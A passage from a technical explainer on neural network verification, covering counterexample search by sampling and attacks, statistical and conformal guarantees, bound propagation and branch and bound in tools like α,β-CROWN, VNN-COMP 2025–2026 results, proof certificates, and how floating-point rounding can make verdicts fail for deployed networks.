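Black-box methods need only the network's outputs, so they also work when gradients are unavailable, for instance because the network runs on someone else's server. The simplest method is to try random inputs. Specification A fails where the inputs differ by more than 0.8, in two corner triangles with a combined area of 0.2² = 0.04. A random point therefore breaks the specification with probability 0.04, and 100 independent draws all miss with probability

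0.96^100 ≈ 0.017

If the specification were y ≤ 0.99, the triangles would have a combined area of 0.01² = 0.0001, and 100 draws would all miss them with probability 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99. Changing the threshold barely affects projected gradient descent, which still gets from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0) in two steps.

Better sampling spreads the points out more evenly. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a forerunner of SobolBox that uses Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each input's range into as many slices as there are samples and places one sample in each slice. Of 100 samples on the small network, exactly 20 would have x1 above 0.8 and exactly 20 would have x2 below 0.2, but the method doesn't guarantee that any sample meets both conditions.

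SobolBox uses Sobol sequences instead, which also spread points evenly across combinations of inputs. A local optimiser then improves the samples with the highest and lowest outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version adds a particle swarm, a group of candidate points that move towards the best ones found so far. It also searches around the results for further counterexamples. It can't handle networks with more than 21,201 inputs.

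The number of samples needed varies widely between networks. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) tests a sampling method that uses previous results to choose new points. The method ran 100 times on each of several ACAS Xu networks, using the earlier requirement that clear-of-conflict should never be the worst-rated option. It needed 36 samples and a hundredth of a second on one network, but 69,740 samples and 19 seconds on another, where it still found no counterexample in four of the 100 runs. Reluplex averaged 39 minutes for this requirement, though on older hardware.

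Black-box methods can also test a whole system, such as a vehicle together with its controller, by running simulations. If each simulation is slow, a faster model can stand in for the system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a neural network on data from the system, then uses attacks or verifiers to find counterexamples in that network. Because the network only approximates the system, these counterexamples may again be false, and each must be checked on the system itself.

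### How many counterexamples these searches find

Many verifiers run an attack or try sample inputs before attempting a proof, since a counterexample makes the proof unnecessary. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline from 2026, shows roughly how much this step can achieve. Its bounding method can only return "unsatisfiable" or "unknown", so all of its satisfiable verdicts came from projected gradient descent. It returned about 85% as many of these verdicts as α,β-CROWN did.

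The 2021 competition also included tools that did not attempt proofs. On ACAS Xu, the best verifiers found 47 counterexamples. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, DNNF found 41 of them with attacks, and a baseline that tried random inputs found 28. Marabou, which used a solver, found 46. On a set of image classifiers, Marabou found 29 counterexamples, while OVAL, which combined an attack with a search for proofs, found 53. DNNF found only two there, so the quality of an attack and its implementation matters a lot.

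Another way to judge an attack is to see whether verifiers find counterexamples it missed. One 2021 benchmark consisted of 72 image queries that had survived an attack with five restarts of 100 steps. No verifier found a counterexample to any of them, and α,β-CROWN proved that at least 58 had none. For the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, the designers chose settings under which a simple gradient attack found nothing, but Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found five counterexamples among its 69 queries in 2025. SobolBox found three without using an encoding, so a different kind of search can find some counterexamples that an attack misses.

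SobolBox entered only nine of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. On those nine, it found 317 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 803. α,β-CROWN's overall total was 1,082, so comparing overall totals makes SobolBox look worse than it did on the benchmarks it entered. The table leaves out one of the nine, on which neither tool found any.

| Benchmark | Inputs | SobolBox | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
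| TLL Verify Bench (lattice networks) | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 2–6 | 6 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 43 | 47 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 215 | 647 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 2–100 | 10 | 50 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 15 | 23 |

On problems with up to six inputs, SobolBox found 77 of the 83 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. It did much worse on most of the larger problems, and safeNLP alone accounts for 432 of the 486 counterexamples by which it fell short. The kind of problem also matters, not just the number of inputs, because satisfying a logic formula requires getting many inputs right at once, and a near miss may give little guidance.

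Attacks can also reveal errors in solvers. When Zhao and colleagues tested Elboher and colleagues' node-merging method with Marabou, the solver returned "unsatisfiable" for 28 simplified networks that did have counterexamples. Using attacks to guide the simplification avoided these errors, because the attacks found counterexamples in the simplified networks. Some of the developers confirmed the fault and traced it to networks with both very large and very small weights.

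In the same experiments, almost all of the 900 local-robustness queries had counterexamples, and the attack settled most of them without calling the solver. Adding attacks to the verification loop made it about 30 times faster on average. But none of the 90 queries about clear-of-conflict advice had a counterexample. The best version of the tool solved 62 of these, and it still needed one solver call per query, because failed attacks can't prove that no counterexample exists.

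### What a failed search means

Supporters of solvers reply that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) point out that an attack tries one input at a time and can never exhaust the search space, whereas their verifier, Oliva, divides the query into finitely many subproblems. Oliva starts with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, which gives a solver some of the advantages of a targeted search while still allowing it to finish with a proof. Zhang and colleagues report speedups of up to 80 times, with the largest benefits on queries that do have counterexamples.

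A search that finds no counterexample is stronger evidence that a specification holds if the search would probably have found one had it existed. Suppose specification A initially has a 50% chance of failing, and that if it fails, 4% of inputs violate it. After 100 random draws without a violation, the probability that it fails drops to about 1.7%. If only 0.01% of inputs would violate it, the same result lowers the probability only to 49.7%. In practice, nobody knows this percentage beforehand, and SoundnessBench shows that designers can plant counterexamples that standard attacks miss.

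SobolBox's errors show the danger of treating a failed search as a proof. On SAT ReLU, where half the formulas are satisfiable, it gave 33 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and no correct "unsatisfiable" verdicts. Across the regular track, it had 55 such results under strict scoring. The total rose to 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth, and the whole increase came from "unsatisfiable" verdicts on safeNLP. Some of those queries may be too close to the limit to decide. In 2026, SobolBox had a separate mode for networks with true-or-false inputs and outputs, and this mode never reports "unsatisfiable".

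### Statistical guarantees

Supporters of sampling can answer that proof is often more than people need. If n independent random inputs produce no violation, one can say with 95% confidence that the share of inputs that break the specification is below p, where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 100 samples, p is about 3%. Reducing p to 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples, and reducing it to one in a billion takes about 3 billion. These numbers are the same whether the network has two inputs or a million, and they do not depend on its activation functions or number of layers.

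The guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If the sampler picks every combination of aircraft positions and speeds equally often, the result is weak evidence about real flights, where some combinations are much more common. It also gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one bad input and can use gradients to look for it. The formula also doesn't apply to the inputs that projected gradient descent visits, because each depends on the one before. But for random sensor noise with a known distribution, a bound on the failure rate may be what an engineer wants.

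Conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee based on ranking. Suppose someone runs the small network on 99 random inputs and the highest output is 0.78. If a hundredth input comes from the same distribution, it is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest output, so the chance that its output exceeds all 99 is at most 1%. This holds for any network and any distribution, provided the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but inputs chosen by an attacker are not, and neither are readings from a sensor that has drifted since the samples were collected.

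The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 samples that could have been drawn. A random input violates specification A with probability 4%, but about 1.8% of such sets contain no violation. Someone who drew one of those sets might conclude that the next input will violate the specification with probability at most 1%, when the true probability is still 4%. Methods that guarantee a low failure rate for the particular samples collected need an additional confidence level, like the 95% above.

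NNV and its successor n2v both offer conformal methods. NNV's developers say its method handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, NNV reported "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, for 190 of 200 queries from an image classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved this for only 100 and found counterexamples for 29. None of NNV's verdicts counted as wrong under strict scoring, but 19 did with the small tolerance. These verdicts may have come from the conformal method. If so, the conflict isn't surprising, since nearly all random changes to an image can be harmless even when an attack finds a harmful one.

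Sampling can also help with proofs. Marzari's *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses samples to estimate the range of values inside a network, then uses those estimates to compute bounds on the output. These bounds are tighter than usual, which reduces the work for a verifier. But a sampled range can be too narrow and exclude real counterexamples, as the upper bound of 0.7 did for specification A in the mixed-integer encoding. The method's soundness guarantee is therefore probabilistic, whereas ordinary bounding methods aim for bounds that hold for every input.

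## The case for proving a bound first

People usually verify a network because they want to use it, so they hope no counterexample exists. Some verifiers therefore try to prove that first. They compute an upper bound on the output, and if it is too high to prove the specification, they divide the problem into parts and try again. On this view, counterexamples lie in the parts where further work never lowers the bound enough.

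### Interval bounds

The basic technique is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. The simplest version stores one interval for each node. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write this as

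u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b
l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b

where l and u are the lower and upper limits, W⁺ is the table of weights with the negative ones set to zero, and W⁻ is the table with the positive ones set to zero. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the small network, z1 = x1 − x2 lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, and so does z2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove specification B, which requires a bound of 1.2 or lower.

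The slack comes from the last step. The intervals record that h1 and h2 can each reach 1, but not that they can't both do so on the same input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a similar example without ReLUs. If x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is 2x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation gives −4 to 4 because it treats the two terms as unrelated.

Errors of this kind grow with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a verifier over two graphics processors, which forced it to use intervals for some inner nodes. The final bounds matched the original ones almost exactly on a shallow network where no inner node needed intervals, but were off by up to 792 on a deeper network.

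Splitting the square recovers the lost information. In the half where x1 ≥ x2, z1 lies between 0 and 1 and z2 between −1 and 0, so the second ReLU is inactive and y is at most 1. In the other half, the roles are reversed and the same limit holds, which proves specification B.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the ranges of x1 and x2 at 0.5 produces four smaller squares, and intervals give y ≤ 1 in each. This works well when there are few inputs. Halving all five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, but halving all 3,072 for a small colour image would give 2^3072. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

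### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN builds on, keeps track of how each limit depends on the network's inputs. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies above or below it. For the small network, the upper lines are the ones from the mixed-integer relaxation, h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. Substituting them gives

y = h1 + h2
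≤ (z1 + 1)/2 + (z2 + 1)/2
= (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2
= 1

The inputs cancel, and specification B follows without a split. A mixed-integer solver gets the same bound by solving a linear program, whereas CROWN needs only substitution.

The inputs don't usually cancel. If the output were y = 0.7h1 + h2, the same steps would give

y ≤ 0.85 − 0.15x1 + 0.15x2

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 at (0, 1), where x1 is as low as possible and x2 is as high as possible. CROWN finds the maximum over a box in the same way for any number of inputs, by checking the sign of each coefficient.

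For the lower line there is a choice. Any line h ≥ λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU. With slopes λ1 and λ2 for the two nodes, the small network satisfies

y ≥ (λ1 − λ2)(x1 − x2)

Slopes of 1 and 0 give y ≥ −1, while two equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN treats these slopes as adjustable numbers α and gradually improves them using gradients, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the method can stop at any point and still have a correct bound. The lower lines also affect upper bounds, because a node with a negative outgoing weight raises the output most when its value is lowest.

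### Branch and bound

When even the best slopes leave the limit too high, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, a general optimisation method. It splits the query into cases and computes new bounds for each. It then discards every case whose bounds satisfy the specification and splits the others again.

The new bounds should take the assumption behind each case into account. Suppose α,β-CROWN makes the first ReLU active, so x1 ≥ x2, and wants an upper limit for z2 = x2 − x1. Over the whole square that limit is 1, at the input (0, 1), which this case excludes. The tool therefore adds β(x1 − x2) to the expression, where β is a number it can choose but which must not be negative. In this case x1 − x2 is never negative either, so the sum is still an upper limit for z2:

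z2 ≤ (1 − β)(x2 − x1)

With β = 0 the bound is 1, and with β = 0.5 it is 0.5. With β = 1 it is 0, so the second ReLU must be inactive. α,β-CROWN also improves β with gradients, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case.

This matters for speed because the remaining work is mostly multiplying tables of numbers, which graphics processors do well. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. The tool also adds extra constraints, called cutting planes, some of which rule out combinations of ReLU states that can't lead to a counterexample. In 2025 its developers added a method for removing the parts of a case that the tool has already shown to be safe. They reported that it cut running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

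Memory limits this approach. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 input nodes and one hidden layer of 262,144 nodes. The weights alone took up about 4 gigabytes, and bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs needed about 27 gigabytes. Dividing both the weights and the bounding calculations between two processors halved the memory each needed. On other wide networks, dividing only the weights cut peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

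Branch and bound can also find counterexamples. For specification A, splitting on the first ReLU removes all the slack, as it did for the solver, and y reaches its limit at (1, 0), which is a real counterexample.

The search for counterexamples can also help the proof. When Charon's attack fails, the tool uses the input that came closest to a violation to decide how to split the region and which bounding method to try. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule for these decisions on sample problems.

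### Tools that follow whole sets

Other tools pass the whole set of allowed inputs through the network and check whether the set of outputs contains a violation. Finding the exact output set usually takes too much computation, so these tools enclose it in a simpler shape.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT use zonotopes, symmetric shapes that they describe with shared symbols. For the small network, one can write

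x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1
x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2

where e1 and e2 can be anything from −1 to 1. Then z1 = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 and z2 = 0.5e2 − 0.5e1, so the description preserves the fact that one is the negative of the other. Each ReLU is enclosed between two parallel lines, which adds a new symbol for the gap:

h1 = 0.5z1 + 0.25 + 0.25e3
h2 = 0.5z2 + 0.25 + 0.25e4

Adding them gives y = 0.5 + 0.25e3 + 0.25e4, which lies between 0 and 1. This again proves specification B without a split.

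A single zonotope can still be too coarse to prove a true property. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a network classifies every allowed input correctly, but one zonotope around its outputs also contains (1.2, 1.2), where the two classes tie. Using a separate zonotope for each case of one ReLU excludes that point and completes the proof.

NNV, n2v and nnenum use star sets, which are defined by linear constraints and so can have less regular shapes. In its exact mode, NNV splits a set in two whenever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. For specification A, this gives two triangles of inputs, and adding the constraint y > 0.8 leaves the region x1 − x2 > 0.8 in one and x2 − x1 > 0.8 in the other. Together, these regions are the complete set of counterexamples, which is much more informative than a single point for someone trying to repair the network. The exact mode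 requires a lot of computation, so NNV first tries two coarser methods.

### Whether these tools encode the network

These tools don't have to give a solver a full list of equations for the network. α,β-CROWN keeps the network's computation graph, which lists its operations and the values passed between them, and attaches bounds to each operation.

A bounding method needs a rule for every operation in the network's computation graph. The rule for a ReLU consists of the same inequalities that a mixed-integer solver uses in its relaxation, and the rule for a sigmoid is a pair of lines that enclose the curve. Writing such a rule requires a mathematical description of the operation and an argument that the rule never excludes a value the operation can produce, so a bounding method can't treat the operation as a black box the way an attack can. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, currently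 has rules only for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, whereas α,β-CROWN also handles tanh, trigonometric functions and transformers.

Bounding tools also benefit from having the specification before they start. Suppose a classifier's correct class always scores exactly 1 more than its rival, but both scores vary widely with the input. Separate bounds on the two scores would overlap and prove nothing. A tool that bounds the difference between them can cancel the variation they share and prove robustness. In this sense, these tools encode both the specification and the network, although they encode the network one operation at a time and with some slack.

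### Results from the competitions

The annual competition offers the broadest evidence for the bounding approach. Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and teams can choose a machine with a graphics processor or one with more ordinary processor cores. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 1,000 queries counts as much as one with 12. Tools earn no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

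In 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the regular track. It settled 2,575 queries, finding counterexamples for 1,082 and proving that 1,493 had none. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 settled queries and PyRAT third with 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the leading tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

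The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them and won again. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for eight of the thirteen tools.

| Place | Tool | Main methods | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several bounding methods, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
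| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Bounds with clause learning | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| 5 | NNV | Sampling, star sets | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Attack, linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 695 | 683 |

The leading tools differ more in the number of proofs they find than in the number of counterexamples. PyRAT found 89 fewer counterexamples and 396 fewer proofs than α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple computes the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but does not split, and its low number of proofs suggests that splitting is important. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor.

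Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the surprise of 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, star sets, α-CROWN-style slope optimisation and a mixed-integer solver with a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN, a tool that builds on years of published research. Vibecheck's developers could draw on that research, so its success shows how quickly AI can turn known methods into a competitive tool. It also adds to the evidence that these methods work.

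The results do not show that bounds beat solvers in general. Marabou is not among the ranked tools in either year, so the results include no direct comparison with a leading SMT-based verifier. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and may favour those their own tools can handle. Several of the leading tools use a solver, Gurobi, for part of the work.

### Why proofs are longer than counterexamples

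For an ACAS Xu network, a counterexample is a list of five numbers, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A proof needs an argument for each case the verifier considered, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs.

Better methods can shorten many proofs. Specification B, for example, needs two cases with intervals but only one with linear bounds. But probably no method always produces short proofs. Verification is in NP because every "yes" answer has a short proof, namely a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if every "no" answer also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Every problem in NP would then have short proofs of "no". Whether this is true is a major open question, and most researchers expect that it is not.

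### Proof certificates

Nobody can confirm an "unsatisfiable" verdict by running the network, so some verifiers supply a proof certificate, a record of why the query is unsatisfiable that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou can produce certificates as trees, where each branching point is a case split and each leaf is a case whose linear constraints contradict each other.

The certificate for each leaf relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. The certificate only has to list those numbers.

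Consider specification B in the case where the first ReLU is active. As before, let g1 = h1 − z1, which is zero when that ReLU is active. Three of the equations are

h1 + h2 − y = 0
h1 − z1 − g1 = 0
x1 − x2 − z1 = 0

Multiplying them by 1, −1 and 1 and adding the results gives

h2 − y + g1 + x1 − x2 = 0

The limits make this impossible. In this case h2 and g1 are at most 0, x1 is at most 1, x2 is at least 0, and a counterexample would need y to be at least 1.2. The left-hand side is therefore at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and can't be zero. The certificate for this leaf is the vector (1, −1, 1), which a checker can confirm with a little arithmetic.

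The limit h2 ≤ 0 needs its own justification. Adding the equations for z1 and z2 gives z1 + z2 = 0, so z2 ≤ 0 when z1 ≥ 0, and the second ReLU must be inactive. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma with its own vector. The other half of the tree has the same structure with the two ReLUs swapped.

To check the whole certificate, a program walks through the tree, confirms that every split covers both cases of a ReLU, and tests each vector, all without any search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one vector grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers involved.

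The main difficulty is the number of vectors, which averaged 302,021 per proof on ACAS Xu with the original method. Isac and colleagues first traced which lemmas each leaf used and deleted the rest, which reduced the average to 59,231. They then looked for lemmas that a leaf used but didn't need. In the example above, the lemma h2 ≤ 0 is necessary, because without it h2 could be as high as 1 and the left-hand side could reach 0.8. If the specification were y ≤ 2.5, the left-hand side would be at most 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 even without the lemma, so the proof wouldn't need it.

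The table shows averages for both steps together, over queries that all versions of the method could solve.

| Test set | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| CORA (image classification) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (other activation functions) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
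| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

On the CORA networks, Marabou spent an average of 1,278 seconds on each query, and checking a proof originally took longer than verification. Shrinking the proofs increased Marabou's time by 24%, but it sped up checking enough to reduce the total time.

Smaller proofs also save memory. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of five hours per query, the original method settled 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. When Isac and colleagues deleted only unused lemmas, it settled 151 and timed out on the other 29, but never ran out of memory. Producing certificates is still slow compared with the best tools of 2026, which settled every query in the competition's ACAS Xu set in under two minutes each, though on faster hardware and without having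 to supply a proof.

Another way to shorten proofs is to simplify the network first. Elboher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a certificate should have two parts: a proof that a smaller network meets the specification, and a proof that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. They use a method from CORA that removes a node and lets its contribution be any value in a known interval. In the small network, one could remove the second ReLU and write

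y = h1 + something between 0 and 1

This network has one ReLU instead of two, and its output never exceeds 2. That bound would prove y ≤ 2.5, given a short interval calculation showing that h2 lies between 0 and 1. It would not prove specification B, so the verifier would have to restore the node. A fast verifier that produces no proofs can handle these attempts, and the slower proof-producing tool only has to run after one succeeds. Elboher and colleagues expect this to produce smaller certificates, but they presented the idea as work in progress and left measurements for later.

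A certificate is only as reliable as its checker. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an alternative checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and its developers can use Imandra to prove it correct. Exact arithmetic is slower, so the checker has several modes that trade reliability for speed. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact fractions, so that nobody has to trust the solver that found the certificate.

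Competition tools do not yet have to provide certificates. The organisers list this as a long-term goal.

### Theorem provers

In an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, Isabelle or Agda, a person states a theorem and guides the proof, while a small program checks every step. For the small network, the proof of specification B would be very short, because a person can see that the network computes the distance between two numbers from 0 to 1. People can rarely find such a pattern in the weights of a trained network, so a hand-guided proof would have to cover the same huge number of cases as a verifier does.

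People tend to use theorem provers for the system around the network. The earlier proof that a car stays on the road used Agda for the car's motion and Marabou for the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this approach to other provers, including Isabelle and Imandra. In Imandra, the network becomes a function with no visible contents, and the property that the external verifier established becomes an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. If the verifier was wrong, the theorem about the whole system may be wrong too. The paper suggests that Imandra could later import and check Marabou's certificates, which would remove the need to trust the verifier's answer.

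*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network's computation graph in the theorem prover Lean and gives every supported operation an exact mathematical meaning. The same graph can run on ordinary inputs or on intervals, and Lean can check bounds produced by an outside tool such as CROWN. This combines fast bounding with a small trusted checker. George and colleagues tried it on examples that included parts of the competition's benchmarks. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors. According to the system's documentation (*6.1. Verification*), calling a model verified means only that it passed a specific check against a specific definition of its behaviour.

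AI systems have made it much faster to write proofs for theorem provers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that its author produced in about 96 hours using Claude Code with Opus 4.6. A comparable proof written by hand had taken several months. The article also describes a Microsoft team that used language models to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures within weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof.

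These are proofs about programs that people designed, where each part has a purpose that a proof can follow. For a trained network, an AI prover could look for hidden regularities, like the distance in the small network, and might use them to replace thousands of cases with one argument. Sooner than that, it could prove that bounding rules and certificate checkers are correct, since these are ordinary programs and every later proof about a network would benefit. Such checkers would also be useful for verifiers written by AI, like Vibecheck, because people can check a certificate without reading the verifier's code.

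## Whether a verdict holds for the network that runs

So far, every verdict about the small network has been about a formula over the real numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so the deployed program computes a slightly different function. A search that runs the deployed program automatically accounts for this rounding, but solvers and bounding tools usually analyze the real-number formula.

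### How rounding spoils an answer

Suppose a computer rounds every result to two significant digits. Specification A requires y ≤ 0.8. On real numbers, the input (0.9, 0.096) gives y = 0.804, so a solver can correctly return it as a counterexample. On this computer the output is 0.80, which the specification allows, so the same input is not a counterexample.

A proof over real numbers can also fail to hold for the network that runs. For inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.094 and 0.5, h2 is always zero, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 0.806. The specification y < 0.81 therefore holds on real numbers, but at (0.9, 0.094) the crude computer rounds 0.806 up to 0.81, which violates the specification.

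Real computers are far more precise. The main libraries for training networks use single precision by default, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The errors are usually tiny, but they can become large when a calculation mixes numbers of very different sizes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1. Single precision gives 0 because it can't represent 2^24 + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 16,777,216. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since a single-precision program that calculates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gets 1.

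Rounding can also break a property that looks obvious on paper. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. In single precision it sometimes does, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show with two inputs:

- SoftSign(15) = 0.9375
- SoftSign(15.00000286…) = 0.93749994…

Single-precision numbers just above 16 lie twice as far apart as those just below it, so the program rounds the sum up when it adds 1 to the second input. The denominator then grows proportionally more than the numerator, so the quotient falls. A solver that treats SoftSign as a function on real numbers could correctly prove that it is monotonic, but the program would still violate the specification.

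### One formula, many programs

A verifier can't solve this problem just by knowing the number format. An ONNX file lists the network's operations but omits many details of how a computer performs them. Manino and colleagues explain that the several fast algorithms for convolution produce slightly different outputs because they round at different points.

Parallel hardware may add up the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the network's output. Szász and colleagues therefore define the output of a deployed network on a given input as the set of all values that can occur. A specification holds for the deployed network only if every value in that set satisfies it.

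Careful bounding tools allow for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact result stays in between. But the interval may not contain the output of a program that adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a tool bounds 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 in single precision, working from left to right. Every step is exact, so the tool gets an interval from 1 to 1. A program that calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision outputs 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24.

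Szász and colleagues prove that such intervals do cover the deployed value if the tool evaluates the sum in the orders that give the smallest and largest results. In general, nobody knows which orders those are, and there are too many possible orders to try them all. Exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, because it would remove rounding error from the tool's analysis of the formula without accounting for rounding in the deployed program. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point numbers, but a user would need to ask whether this refers to the tool's own rounding or the deployed network's.

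Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the numerical precision or the order of operations in the deployed program. All the verifiers they tested gave verdicts that did not hold for the deployed versions. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most to people who receive a network from someone they don't trust.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find inputs that expose unsound verdicts from two verifiers, and said researchers were paying the issue too little attention. Szász and colleagues also cite work from 2021 that exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver, which can make the verdict wrong even for the formula.

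### Counterexamples that failed on replay

Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition violated the specification on the hardware where a tool had found them but not on the hardware the organisers used to check them. The organisers had not seen this in earlier competitions.

They therefore scored the results twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if the output broke the specification when they ran the network again. Under the tolerant rule, it also counted if the output came within 10^−6 of breaking the specification. The table shows how many results counted as errors under each rule, including missing or invalid counterexamples, and how many "unsatisfiable" verdicts counted as correct.

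| Tool | Errors, strict | Errors, tolerant | "Unsatisfiable", strict | "Unsatisfiable", tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

A tolerance of one millionth added 433 errors. For every tool, the number of extra errors equals the drop in its correct "unsatisfiable" verdicts, so every extra error was a verdict now contradicted by a near miss that the tolerance accepts as a counterexample. SobolBox only estimates output ranges, so its verdicts were always open to doubt. NeuralSAT, CORA and PyRAT are designed to prove their verdicts, and the 32 they lost may well be correct for the original specification.

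The choice of rule also affected the ranking: under the tolerant rule, NNV fell from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

### Why a tolerance changes the question

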